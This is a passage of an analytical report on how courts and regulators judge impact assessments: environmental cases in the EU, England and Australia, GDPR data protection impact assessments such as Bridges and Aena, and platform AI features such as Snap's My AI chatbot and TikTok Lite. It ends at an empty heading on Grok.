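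Greenpeace UK reported that the order barred the companies from extracting oil or gas while the government reconsidered, but still let construction continue, which Shell welcomed, according to Argus Media. The Judiciary of Scotland's *Petitions of Greenpeace Ltd and Uplift for judicial review* (2025) explains that the government and its regulator could take the decisions again with the emissions included, so they were free to reapprove both fields.

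### Protected sites in the EU

EU law is stricter for places that member states have designated under the Habitats Directive, a 1992 law protecting rare species and habitats. Under Article 6(3) of the directive, the authority first screens a project for whether it might significantly affect the site. If it might, the project needs an "appropriate assessment", and the authority may approve it only after establishing that it will not harm the site's integrity, which roughly means the features the site exists to protect.

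*Waddenzee* (2004) concerned Dutch government licences for boats to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea, a stretch of tidal flats where large numbers of birds feed. Conservation groups objected that dredging damaged the flats and took the birds' food. The EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may approve such an activity only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains as to the absence of such effects". It based this on the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a serious risk before anyone has proved it. EU courts have also applied the principle to pesticides and feed additives.

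In *Sweetman v An Bord Pleanála* (2013), the Court of Justice considered a road around Galway that Ireland's planning board had approved. The road would permanently destroy about one and a half of the roughly 270 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat, in a protected site. The board considered the damage locally severe but thought the site as a whole would keep its integrity. The Court disagreed, at least where the loss is lasting and the habitat is one of the reasons for protecting the site. It also said that an assessment may not have gaps and must contain "complete, precise and definitive findings and conclusions" that can remove all reasonable scientific doubt. Sullivan, by contrast, had expected gaps and relied on consultation to expose them.

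In *People Over Wind* (2018), the Court of Justice held that an authority may not count measures to avoid or reduce harm at the screening stage, when it decides whether a project needs a full assessment. A developer wanted to lay a cable from an Irish wind farm to the grid, and silt from the works might have reached a river that was home to the Nore pearl mussel, a very rare species. The developer's consultants advised that the project didn't need a full assessment, partly because it included measures to keep silt out of the water. Under the ruling, a developer can still rely on such measures in the full assessment, where it has to show that they will work. The rule is stricter than the one in *Gillespie*, where the judges accepted that a minister could sometimes count simple and well-established remedies when he decided whether a project needed an environmental statement.

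Together these rulings change which side loses when a project's effects are uncertain. If scientists can't tell whether a landfill will contaminate groundwater, an English council may reasonably side with the developer, and an objector then has to show that no reasonable council could have done so. Under *Waddenzee*, an objector only has to point to a reasonable doubt, such as one left by a missing study, and the developer has to remove it before a project such as the cockle fishing can go ahead.

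Even when an authority must meet a strict test, courts may defer to its judgment that it has done so. While the UK was an EU member, the English Court of Appeal held in *Smyth v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2015) that judges should check an authority's finding of no reasonable doubt only for reasonableness.

### Australia: when is a regulator "reasonably satisfied"?

In Australia's offshore oil and gas industry, the company writes the assessment, a specialist regulator accepts or rejects it, and the courts review the regulator's decision. A company commits an offence if it starts work without an accepted "environment plan". The regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), must accept a plan if it is "reasonably satisfied" that the plan meets certain criteria. Among other things, the plan must demonstrate that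 the company will reduce the risks to as low as reasonably practicable and to an acceptable level, and that it has consulted everyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the work may affect.

Under the legislation, the test is whether NOPSEMA is satisfied that the plan meets the criteria. A court therefore decides whether NOPSEMA reached its view reasonably, rationally and on a correct understanding of the law, not whether the plan really meets the criteria. This review can still be demanding, as Santos found when it planned to drill up to eight gas wells in the Timor Sea, 138 km north of the Tiwi Islands. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan, complained that the company had not consulted the islands' traditional owners, who have spiritual ties to the sea there and hunt and gather in it.

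In *Tipakalippa v National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (No 2)* (2022), Justice Mordecai Bromberg of the Federal Court of Australia stressed that Tipakalippa had to show more than a wrong conclusion by the regulator, NOPSEMA. He rejected a separate argument that NOPSEMA's acceptance of Santos's environment plan was invalid simply because Santos had not consulted the traditional owners. But he set the acceptance aside because of two faults in how NOPSEMA had satisfied itself that the plan met the legal requirements. Santos had not explained in the plan how it had worked out whom to consult, so NOPSEMA could not tell whether anyone was missing. NOPSEMA had also failed to consider material in the plan about the Tiwi Islanders' connection to the sea.

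Santos appealed and lost in December 2022, though for a different reason. Naylor (2023), in *Reasonable satisfaction of consultation*, explains that the three appeal judges focused on the word "interests", which they held to include cultural and spiritual interests as well as legal rights. Santos had read the word too narrowly, and NOPSEMA had adopted that reading. A regulator that accepts a company's assessment therefore also accepts any legal error in it, and a court will not defer to the regulator on that error.

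The following year NOPSEMA accepted a plan by Woodside, another gas company, for a seismic survey off Western Australia, using sound to map rock under the seabed. NOPSEMA was not satisfied that Woodside had consulted all the First Nations people whose cultural interests the survey might affect, so it accepted the plan on condition that Woodside consulted them before starting. Raelene Cooper, a Mardudhunera elder and one of the people Woodside still had to consult, went to court.

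Colvin (2023), in *Cooper v NOPSEMA (No 2)*, held that NOPSEMA had no power to do this. The regulations let it accept a plan that fell short of the criteria, but only with conditions "applying to operations for the activity", and consulting people is not part of operating a survey. His other main reason was that a company, and through it NOPSEMA, finds out what the risks are by consulting, so NOPSEMA can't judge whether the risks are acceptable until consultation has finished. Under the conditions, if Woodside had learned of a new cultural site, it would have decided for itself whether its precautions were good enough and then told NOPSEMA. Colvin wrote that this handed part of NOPSEMA's task to the company. In a statement the same day, *Scarborough Court Decision* (2023), NOPSEMA said that it had not been satisfied that Woodside had identified all the risks, and that it had taken advice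 because the regulations were potentially ambiguous.

Challengers have done less well when attacking NOPSEMA's judgement about the risks themselves. *Doctors for the Environment (Australia) Incorporated v NOPSEMA (No 2)* (McElwaine, 2025) concerned a plan for production from Woodside's Scarborough gas field. Woodside estimated that its customers' use of the gas would release 162 million tonnes of greenhouse gases over five years and 778 million over the life of the project. An association of doctors argued that NOPSEMA could not be satisfied that these emissions were acceptable unless the plan defined an acceptable level.

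McElwaine dismissed the case on 22 August 2025. The regulations cover everything from small surveys to whole gas fields, and he read them as letting NOPSEMA judge what is acceptable and how precisely a plan must state it. In any case, he thought Woodside had given a level. Woodside had calculated that, in a worst case where its gas displaced no dirtier fuel, the whole project would use 0.37% of the carbon the world could still emit while keeping an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It called this negligible.

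He also allowed Woodside to promise further, unspecified measures if yearly reviews showed that its gas was not displacing dirtier fuels. This is consistent with *Cooper*, where a promise to consult later was not enough, because the regulations treat consultation and control measures differently. They require a plan to show that the company "has carried out" its consultation, but they define a control measure broadly enough to include a procedure for deciding what to do next. The doctors' complaint still has some merit. Woodside promised to keep its customers' emissions below 162 million tonnes, the same amount it had forecast, and a limit equal to the forecast doesn't explain why that amount is acceptable.

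On 7 August 2026, in *Wilderness Society Ltd v National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority*, Abraham (2026) dismissed a challenge to NOPSEMA's acceptance of Santos's plan to run its Reindeer gas platform and then shut down production. NOPSEMA may accept a plan only if it is reasonably satisfied that the company can meet the costs arising from the activity. The Wilderness Society argued that Santos should have shown that it could also pay to dismantle the platform. Abraham held that the requirement applies to the activity for which the company is seeking approval. Santos intended to submit a separate plan for dismantling in 2028–29, and the Society had not challenged NOPSEMA's finding that this work lay outside the current plan. A company that seeks approval in stages can therefore postpone some of what it has to demonstrate.

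### One gas well under three tests

Suppose a company wants to drill a gas well near a bay where 300 porpoises raise their young. Drilling is noisy, and at two earlier wells porpoises left but came back within a month. At another, a quarter of them never returned, and biologists don't know why. The company reports all of this, concludes that lasting harm is unlikely, and promises to stop drilling if the number of porpoises falls by a tenth.

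The company's statement would probably pass the English test. A reasonable authority could agree that lasting harm is unlikely, and it could approve the well even if it expected the loss of some porpoises. If the company had overlooked the bad result and a wildlife charity had pointed it out during consultation, the statement would probably still be adequate as long as the authority considered the charity's evidence. But if the company had left out the emissions from burning the gas, the approval would be unlawful under *Finch*.

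Suppose the bay is an EU site protected for its porpoises. The company can't use its promise to avoid a full assessment. The authority would give the promise little weight in that assessment, because stopping after the porpoises have left wouldn't help if they don't come back. The bad result at the earlier well leaves a reasonable doubt, so the authority must refuse permission unless an exception applies. The company could reapply if it learned, for example, that the fish near that well had died out in the same year for an unrelated reason.

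In Australia, NOPSEMA could accept the plan if it reasonably thought the company had done everything practicable and the remaining risk was acceptable. The promise to stop drilling would count as a control measure. NOPSEMA could also reasonably decide the risk was too high, and a court would be unlikely to interfere with either decision. But if the company had never spoken to the families who fish in the bay, NOPSEMA could not accept the plan, even if the porpoises were safe and the company agreed to consult them before it started drilling.

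### Do strict tests stop useful projects?

Critics say strict tests block useful projects over doubts that nobody can resolve. Ecologists can rarely give definitive findings about what animals will do, and a developer can't remove a doubt by spending more if the science doesn't exist. The test in Article 6(3) also gives no weight to what people lose when an authority refuses a project, even one like the wind farm connection in *People Over Wind*. Sullivan called it "an unrealistic counsel of perfection" to expect full information in every environmental statement. He thought that if courts punished every omission, developers would defensively include every scrap of data, making the important issues harder to find.

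Much of this criticism doesn't apply to *Finch* or *Cooper*. Surrey could have had the emissions estimated, and Woodside could have finished its consultation. A developer or authority could correct either failure with ordinary work, and neither court required proof that the project was harmless. Delay can be expensive, as Shell's figures suggest, but Ericht reduced the cost by letting construction continue. The companies could also have avoided much of that cost by including the emissions in their assessments while the law was unsettled.

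The criticism is stronger against *Waddenzee*, because that test does turn unresolved doubt into a refusal. Its defenders can answer that the doubt has to be reasonable. Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, wrote that absolute certainty was almost impossible to attain and that the test did not require it. The test also applies only to sites that governments have chosen to protect, where a mistake may be permanent. Even then, Article 6(4) of the directive allows an authority to approve a project despite a negative assessment if there is no alternative, the project serves an overriding public interest, and the government compensates for the damage, for example by restoring the same habitat elsewhere.

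The exception addresses the complaint that the law ignores a project's benefits, but it is harder to use when the harm is uncertain. The Court of Justice has held that an authority must know what damage to expect before it uses the exception, because otherwise it can't weigh the damage against the benefits or work out the compensation. An authority can do both for a road that will destroy a measured area of limestone. Doing so is much harder for the gas well, where the authority doesn't know whether it would have to compensate for the loss of 75 porpoises or none.

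## When does a data protection impact assessment fail the legal test?

A DPIA fails if the organisation finishes it too late, omits something the law requires, or bases its conclusion on faulty reasoning. European regulators have faulted organisations on each of these grounds. The leading British case, *Bridges*, is harder to classify. The police had written their assessment with some care, but it failed mainly because they were wrong about the law.

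### What Articles 35 and 36 require

The EU's duty to assess high-risk processing comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law. Under Article 35(7), the assessment must contain at least:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned
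4. the measures planned to address those risks, protect the data and demonstrate compliance

A GDPR assessment must address necessity and proportionality, which section 64, the British provision for police forces, does not list. This requirement makes a GDPR assessment more demanding than an American environmental impact statement. A US agency must compare alternatives but may then choose a harmful one, whereas an organisation under the GDPR must explain why a less intrusive method would not be enough.

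The organisation must carry out the assessment before it starts processing, and review it if the risks change. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and it can forbid the processing.

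The weakness of this duty is that the organisation rates the risk itself. If a school decides that scanning pupils' fingerprints leaves only a medium risk, it doesn't consult the data protection authority. Even if the authority would have rated the risk high, it may learn of the scanning only when a parent complains.

Organisations that do consult the regulator sometimes get a favourable reply. In July 2025 the Spanish authority, the AEPD, replied to a consultation about using biometric data to control access to the premises of the Guardia Civil, a national police force. In that reply, *Consulta Previa (Art. 36 RGPD)*, the AEPD accepted that the assessment had justified the need for biometrics. The law firm ECIJA suggested in *Nuevo informe jurídico de la AEPD sobre el uso de biometría* (2025) that this could be a turning point in the AEPD's approach.

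### Why the police assessment failed on appeal

In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the High Court upheld South Wales Police's assessment. The court took its test, which is lenient towards conscientious work, from cases on the public sector equality duty. That duty also requires a public body to think ahead and decide what precautions to take. The court gave weight to the Information Commissioner's guidance on DPIAs as well, but warned that the guidance did not replace the words of section 64.

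In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on the same document. The judges thought some of the criticism was unjustified. The police had explained how the cameras worked, acknowledged that people might find them intrusive, and written that they intended to process as many faces as possible. They had also considered Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the police to interfere with it only if they act in accordance with the law, for a legitimate aim, and in a necessary and proportionate way. The police concluded that their system would meet these conditions.

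That conclusion was the mistake, because the court had already held earlier in the judgment that the system was not "in accordance with the law". The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered "persons where intelligence is required", which could include almost anyone. Because the police believed that their rules were sufficient, they had not properly assessed the risks of this discretion or planned any measures to address them. For example, if an officer had added a journalist to the list to find out whom she was meeting, the assessment would not have protected her.

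The failure was therefore one of legal reasoning. The Court of Appeal did not reject the High Court's test, but its ruling is harsher on assessors than the test's wording suggests. The police lost even though they had tried to deal with Article 8 and had reached a view that two High Court judges shared. This is probably because courts defer to an assessor's judgement about risk but not about law. Australian judges made a similar distinction when they refused to defer to NOPSEMA after it had adopted Santos's misreading of the word "interests".

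It is debatable how far the ruling applies to DPIAs in general. Once the court had found the system unlawful, a DPIA that had concluded it was lawful was bound to fail. The judges did not find that the harm to passers-by outweighed the benefits, and they rejected a separate argument that the police had acted disproportionately. They also left several complaints about the DPIA undecided because these fell outside the ground of appeal. These included complaints that it did not discuss the effect on protesters, the longer retention of data about people the software had wrongly matched, or possible racial and gender bias.

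### A test for bias that the police never ran

The judges considered bias separately, under the equality duty. Edward Bridges, the claimant, complained that South Wales Police had never found out whether the software was biased. He did not allege bias, and nobody had evidence of it.

The police relied partly on a review by one of their own constables, Dominic Edgell, who concluded he had seen no bias. He examined 290 alerts from deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018, 208 of them false. The software was wrong in 66% of the alerts about men and 82% of those about women, although many of the women's false alerts involved the same two people, whose generic features were easy to confuse with other people's. About 98% of both the true and the false alerts concerned white people.

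The court replied that he had the wrong statistics. To measure bias, he needed to know how many people of each sex and ethnicity had walked past the cameras, but the system deleted the data of nearly everyone it did not match. About 1.5% of the false alerts involved people who were not white. That share would be expected if the crowd was 98.5% white, but if it was 99.5% white, people who were not white would have been about three times as likely as white people to trigger a false alert.

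The software's supplier said it had trained the program on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but it kept the details confidential. The judges thought this might be understandable commercially, but that a public authority could not meet its own duty by citing a supplier's confidentiality. They also noted that the police had obtained the supplier's statement only in response to the lawsuit.

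The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the judges pointed out that people misidentify faces too. The police added that this was only a trial, but the judges thought it was, if anything, more important to gather such information before or during a trial.

Tomlinson (2020) describes *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* as the first successful legal challenge to live facial recognition. The High Court had seen no reason to suspect the particular software the police used. The Court of Appeal called that putting "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking information they should have looked for. The police had to take reasonable steps to inquire even though nobody had shown that their software was at fault, and their failure to test it counted against them even though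 it might have passed. American objectors to a nuclear reactor, by contrast, had to show the regulator enough to make further inquiry reasonable.

### Facial recognition in Spanish airports

The largest GDPR fine imposed in Spain also concerned facial recognition. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2962* records that the AEPD fined Aena, which runs the country's main airports, €10,043,002 under Article 35 on 6 November 2025.

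Aena had given passengers the option of using their faces instead of documents at security checks, boarding gates and bag drops. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*, the pilots began in 2019 and registered more than 62,000 people. Aena later extended the system to eight airports and stopped it in June 2024. The system identified each traveller by searching all the facial templates in a central database, so a single breach could have exposed everyone registered.

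The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) says that Aena had not done a DPIA, while Aena (2025) says that it completed its assessments before the programmes started. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a DPIA. Aena had written documents, but the AEPD found that they did not meet the requirements of Article 35, so in the AEPD's view the company had launched without a valid assessment. Flawed content or reasoning can therefore also mean that a company did not complete a DPIA in time.

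The central defect was the reasoning about necessity. The AEPD found that Aena had not shown why it needed biometrics when it could have used QR codes, digital boarding passes or document scans. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures*, which gets the fine wrong, reports that the AEPD had suggested contactless identity cards. Aena had replied that these would identify passengers just as well but would not speed up the queues as it wanted. Aena had also not stated which risks lacked adequate safeguards, how often it would review the assessment or who would be responsible.

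Aena consulted the regulator, the AEPD, twice in 2020 and acknowledged that the processing was high-risk, but according to The Spanish Eye it did not correct the shortcomings that the AEPD identified. The consultations then became evidence against Aena, because they showed that it had known what it had to do.

Aena stressed that passengers had consented and that no data had leaked. Consent can give an organisation a legal basis for using biometric data, but it doesn't remove the duty to assess the risks, and the absence of leaks is weak evidence that an assessment was sound. Aena's better argument was that expectations had changed between 2019 and 2024 and that the AEPD should judge its work by the standards of the time. The AEPD rejected this, saying Aena had known since the first consultations that it must justify the processing as proportionate. Aena called the fine disproportionate and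 announced that it would challenge the decision in court. The AEPD had also ordered it to keep the system switched off until it completed a lawful DPIA.

Aena might now find it easier to show necessity, because the AEPD (2026) published new guidance on biometric access control on 3 December. The existence of a card or code does not by itself make biometrics unnecessary, according to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026). The organisation must check and document whether a less intrusive alternative would serve the purpose equally well. Aena could argue that identity cards are slower, but it would need evidence, such as a timed comparison at a boarding gate. It would also still have to address the risks of central storage.

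Outsiders can check the AEPD's reasoning more easily than Aena's. The AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública* refused a request for the case file, partly because the file contained risk analyses and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It referred the applicant to the published decision instead.

An authority can act before a system launches. In October, the AEPD (2026) issued warnings to two Spanish councils about projects to add artificial intelligence to video surveillance.

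### Greek migrant camps and identity cards

The Greek authority has asked for a DPIA even earlier than the start of processing. It investigated two systems that the Ministry of Migration and Asylum introduced at camps for asylum seekers on five Aegean islands. Centaur monitored the camps with cameras, drones and behaviour-analysis software. Hyperion used cards and fingerprints to control entry and exit for residents, staff and aid workers.

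The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine* calls the ministry's assessments "substantially incomplete and limited in scope". The authority also found that the ministry had not cooperated with the investigation. In April 2024, the authority fined the ministry €175,000 and gave it three months to comply with the GDPR. EDRi's *Greek Ministry of Asylum and Migration face a record-breaking €175,000 fine* attributes €100,000 of the total to breaches of Article 35 and of Article 25, which requires organisations to build data protection into a system's design.

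According to Computer Weekly, the authority objected that the ministry had no complete and coherent assessment before it procured the systems. Article 35 requires an assessment before processing starts, but Article 25 gives an organisation reason to begin sooner. Before signing a contract, a ministry can still choose cards without fingerprints or cameras without behaviour analysis. Afterwards, it has paid for those features and has a reason to defend them, so an assessment is more likely to justify the purchase than to change it.

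Later in 2024 the authority fined another Greek ministry €150,000 over new identity cards that contain biometric data. *Hellenic Data Protection Authority* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that the ministry carried out its DPIA late and that the DPIA had deficiencies. The ministry had also given citizens too little information.

The Greek cases show that penalties for missing or late assessments can be slow to arrive. The authority learned of Centaur at the end of 2021 and issued its decision more than two years later. An authority can order an organisation to repair its assessment, but by then people may have been subject to the system for years.

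### A hospital that assessed the risk to itself

A risk assessment done on time can also be inadequate if it covers the wrong risks. Attackers blocked the computer systems of a children's hospital in Białystok, Poland, and may have accessed the data of about 2,000 employees. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 17 Jun* (2025) reports that the Polish regulator found the hospital's risk analysis flawed because the hospital had considered the risks to itself rather than to the people whose data it held.

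A data breach can harm the people whose data is stolen far more than it harms the organization that held it. Suppose thieves copy a list of nurses' home addresses. The hospital still has its own copy and can keep treating patients, so the harm to it is small. But the theft could be disastrous for a nurse hiding from a violent former partner. A hospital that only asks how an attack would disrupt its work will give such a list too little protection.

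The Polish hospital had relied on an audit under cybersecurity law, which is mainly about keeping services running. Its documents were inconsistent and did not identify which processes it had analysed or connect them to particular threats. It had no proper procedure for testing whether it could recover its data, and after the attack it could not restore everything.

TechGDPR describes the document as a risk analysis and does not call it a DPIA. But the same error would undermine a DPIA, because Article 35(7) requires an assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms. The main fault was in the reasoning, and the inconsistent records made it worse.

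### The 2026 template

On 10 March 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted a standard *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* for public consultation. Organisations can keep their own method of analysing risk and use the template to record the main results.

The assessor first describes the processing, including who is responsible, what the assessment leaves out and why, and what happens to the data from collection to deletion. They then set out the legal basis and the safeguards, marking each one as planned, partly implemented or implemented. To count as implemented, a safeguard must work in the live system, "not just on paper". The assessor must also give evidence that the processing works, that it is the least intrusive option, and that its benefits justify its effects on people.

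The template distinguishes between risks that exist even when everything works as designed and everyone follows the rules, and risks that arise from faults, mistakes or attacks. This distinction is useful because organisations may find it easier to think of hackers than of harms their own plan would cause. The problem in *Bridges* was of the first kind, because an officer could have put almost anyone on a watchlist without breaking a rule.

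The assessor rates each risk by likelihood and severity, typically multiplying the two. On a four-point scale, an unlikely leak that would endanger an informant's life scores 4 (1 × 4), the same as a minor nuisance rated 2 for both likelihood and severity. The EDPB therefore notes that a very severe risk may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. The assessor adds further measures to address any unacceptable risks, then estimates the residual risk.

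The assessor then records the advice of the organisation's data protection officer, explains how the organisation acted on it and, where appropriate, includes the views of the people affected or the reasons for not seeking them. Finally, the assessor decides whether to abandon the plan, consult the authority, proceed, or proceed on stated conditions.

A template like this should help most to prevent omissions. The Polish hospital would have found it hard to fill in the risk section without connecting its processes to threats, and Aena would have seen a field for less intrusive alternatives. A template also makes a regulator's work easier, because the same information is in the same place each time.

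The EDPB's template is less likely to help with bad reasoning. The police in *Bridges* had already considered Article 8 and got it wrong, and another field on the form would not have corrected that. According to PPC Land, the AEPD criticised Aena partly for relying solely on Gestiona, the AEPD's own risk analysis software. The EDPB expects all authorities to accept the format of its template easily, but a regulator can still reject what an organisation writes in it.

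The EDPB could make it less tempting to fill in the form mechanically by changing the last field, where the assessor may "optionally" justify the final decision. The sections on necessity and proportionality already require reasons, but the assessor completes them before estimating the residual risk. An organisation can therefore record a serious residual risk, tick "proceed" and never explain why it thinks that risk is worth taking.

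## How have regulators judged risk assessments for AI features on consumer platforms?

Regulators have so far mostly made platforms fix weak or missing assessments after launch rather than fining them. The most detailed decision came from the UK Information Commissioner in 2024 and concerned a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The European Commission and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, have since opened cases about whether platforms assessed new features before releasing them. Not all of those features use AI, but the same duties apply.

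### Snap's chatbot

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. Its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the feature is dated 24 February. Three days later, Snap released the chatbot, My AI, to subscribers of its paid service, Snapchat+. It made My AI available to all UK users on 19 April.

According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sent a user's question to OpenAI, whose language model wrote the answer. It included the user's earlier questions, an indication of whether the user was under 18 and, if they had shared their location, their city. If the question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, Snap also sent it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement.

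Snap sometimes releases new features to subscribers first to see how its keenest users respond. The group that tried My AI before its general release was unusually young. About 35.5% of My AI's daily users in that period were aged 13–17, whereas that age group makes up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK.

In March Snap asked for a meeting with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and put its chatbot My AI on the draft agenda, but they didn't meet until 20 April, the day after the chatbot's general release. The ICO then asked informally for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Snap declined, calling it a "live document", so the Commissioner formally demanded every version. Snap provided four, the last dated 26 May.

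On 6 October 2023 the Commissioner provisionally concluded that none of Snap's first four DPIAs met Article 35. He proposed ordering Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until he had confirmed that a revised DPIA complied. Snap sent him a fifth version on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. On 21 May 2024 he decided that the fifth version complied, so he made no order.

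### The fourth and fifth versions compared

| What Article 35(7) requires | Fourth version (26 May 2023) | Fifth version (22 November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing | No user numbers, and no clear account of advertising uses or of how long Snap kept data | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did with the data, with user numbers and retention periods |
| Necessity and proportionality | A comparison with search engines and older chatbots that did not consider how generative AI might change what people shared | A discussion of whether people would share more data, or more sensitive data, with My AI |
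| Risks to people | One-word ratings without reasons | Reasons for the likelihood and severity of seven general risks, and a separate analysis for teenagers |
| Measures against the risks | Brief references to internal policies | Specific safeguards, their effect on each risk, the residual risk, and the alternatives Snap had rejected |

Across versions of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for My AI, Snap changed its risk ratings less than its reasons for them. Boardman's *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* gives an example from the earlier versions, in which Snap rated the likelihood of biased or misleading answers "probable", the severity "significant" and the overall risk "high", without further analysis. In the fifth version, Snap gave the same three ratings to the risk that teenagers would not understand what My AI did with their data, but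 explained that teenagers were unfamiliar with the technology and might therefore be less likely to exercise their rights. It also set out how it would inform them, and concluded that the residual risk was low. A critic could then dispute a particular step in the reasoning, for instance by showing that teenagers don't read the notices.

The safeguards also became easier to check. In the first four versions, Snap said its data policies virtually eliminated the risk of someone tracking users' conversations, but it did not describe those policies. In the first three, it also relied on a pop-up notice telling users not to share sensitive information. It then moved that instruction to a support page without explaining why, despite evidence that users were sharing such information. In the fifth version, Snap described who could see conversations and how it controlled their access. It also listed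 protections for teenagers, such as telling OpenAI's model when a user was under 18 and letting parents see whether their child used My AI.

Boardman, a data protection lawyer, says one lesson of the decision is that "longer is better". She also suggests that large language models could help companies write out the reasoning the ICO wants. They probably could, but a detailed document would then be weaker evidence that anyone at the company had thought about the risks.

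### A "high" risk recorded by mistake

In all four early versions of its risk assessment for My AI, Snap rated the residual risk to users aged 13–17 "high" and marked it "accepted". A rating like that triggers the duty to consult the Commissioner under Article 36, but Snap launched My AI without doing so.

In reply to the provisional notice, Snap said the rating was an error. A senior executive stated that staff had met several times on 22–24 February 2023 and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk for teenagers to medium. The executive said the team recorded this wrongly in the first version and repeated the mistake without noticing. The Commissioner remarked that Snap had called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", yet had made such an important error four times. He also found Snap's account of the error somewhat inconsistent. But he accepted the explanation and found no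 breach of Article 36.

The explanation is believable, since a company trying to avoid the regulator probably would not write "high" in its records four times. But accepting it weakens Article 36 further, because a company can then correct its own rating afterwards with a witness statement. The error also suggests that the DPIA had little influence on the launch, since anyone using it to decide whether My AI was ready should have questioned a line that accepted a high risk to children.

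### What the Commissioner did not decide

The Commissioner found that Snap had considered the right questions, but he did not say whether several of its answers were correct. For example, he made no finding on whether Snap's prediction that people would if anything be "more tentative" with My AI than with traditional online services was reasonable. He also did not decide whether Snap could lawfully keep conversations for as long as it did, or whether it had a valid legal basis for using the data. He wrote that his decision "should not be considered an endorsement" of Snap's conclusions about how generative AI would affect the data people shared.

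This resembles the way American courts review an environmental impact statement. It is arguably more lenient than the *Bridges* test the Commissioner quoted, which requires reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry. He could have asked what enquiry supported the prediction about tentative users. Snap had kept a daily log of problems with My AI's answers from April to June 2023, and the Commissioner cited it as evidence that My AI was processing data about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation. He could have started with that log, although it couldn't show whether people shared more with My AI than with a search engine.

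The Commissioner stopped there because Article 35 requires an organisation to assess its processing, while other articles determine whether the processing is lawful, and he had not investigated My AI under those. Parents who read that My AI's DPIA "complies" could easily take it to mean that the processing is lawful.

### Can an assessment be nine months late?

Article 35 requires the assessment "prior to the processing", but Snap produced a compliant one almost nine months after it first released My AI. The Commissioner did not rule that this delay was acceptable. An enforcement notice of the kind he had proposed sets out what a company must do to comply in future, so it had no purpose once Snap had complied. Boardman points out that fines and reprimands differ because they address past conduct. But the Commissioner limited his decision to Snap's compliance as of 22 November 2023, so he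 never finally ruled on whether the version of the assessment Snap had at launch broke the law. The ICO announced no fine when it closed the case.

The ICO defends its decision in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) by saying that its investigation made Snap review the risks more thoroughly and show that it had put safeguards in place. Stephen Almond, the ICO director who signed the decision, called the case a "warning shot for industry" and said companies must assess the risks before they bring products to market. The defence has some merit, because Snap revised its pop-up notice in December 2023 and later let parents switch My AI off, and a fine for past conduct would not have made either change. Some details in the fifth version of the assessment, such as the number of people using My AI, were also unavailable before launch.

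However, Snap could have explained its ratings and noticed that many of its users were teenagers before launch. The outcome also gives companies an incentive to release first and assess carefully later. Suppose two rivals build similar chatbots. One spends nine months on a careful assessment before release, while the other releases at once with a page of one-word ratings and writes a careful assessment only when the regulator objects. If the regulator accepts both assessments and fines neither company, the second has had nine extra months to win customers. It risked an order to switch off its chatbot, but it could avoid one by improving its assessment in time.

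The second company might have fared worse in Spain, where the AEPD fined Aena for launching with assessments that fell short.

### TikTok Lite

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a regulator a better chance to act early. It requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, and to send the European Commission a report before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission can therefore see that a platform has not sent a report without having to judge the quality of an assessment.

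TikTok launched a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme let adult users earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). The Commission feared that this would encourage addictive behaviour, especially in children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to supply its risk assessment for the app.

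TikTok did not provide a risk assessment for its TikTok Lite Rewards programme. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April 2024 and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. On 5 August, the Commission closed the case by legally binding TikTok to its promises to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got round the withdrawal.

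The Commission stopped the programme within weeks because it didn't have to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone. The settlement gives other platforms little guidance because the Commission did not rule on what an adequate report would have contained. TikTok told Euronews (2024) that it was pleased with the "amicable resolution", and it had given up fairly little, since the programme was only a few weeks old. A company is likely to resist harder when the feature is important to its business.

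### Grok on X

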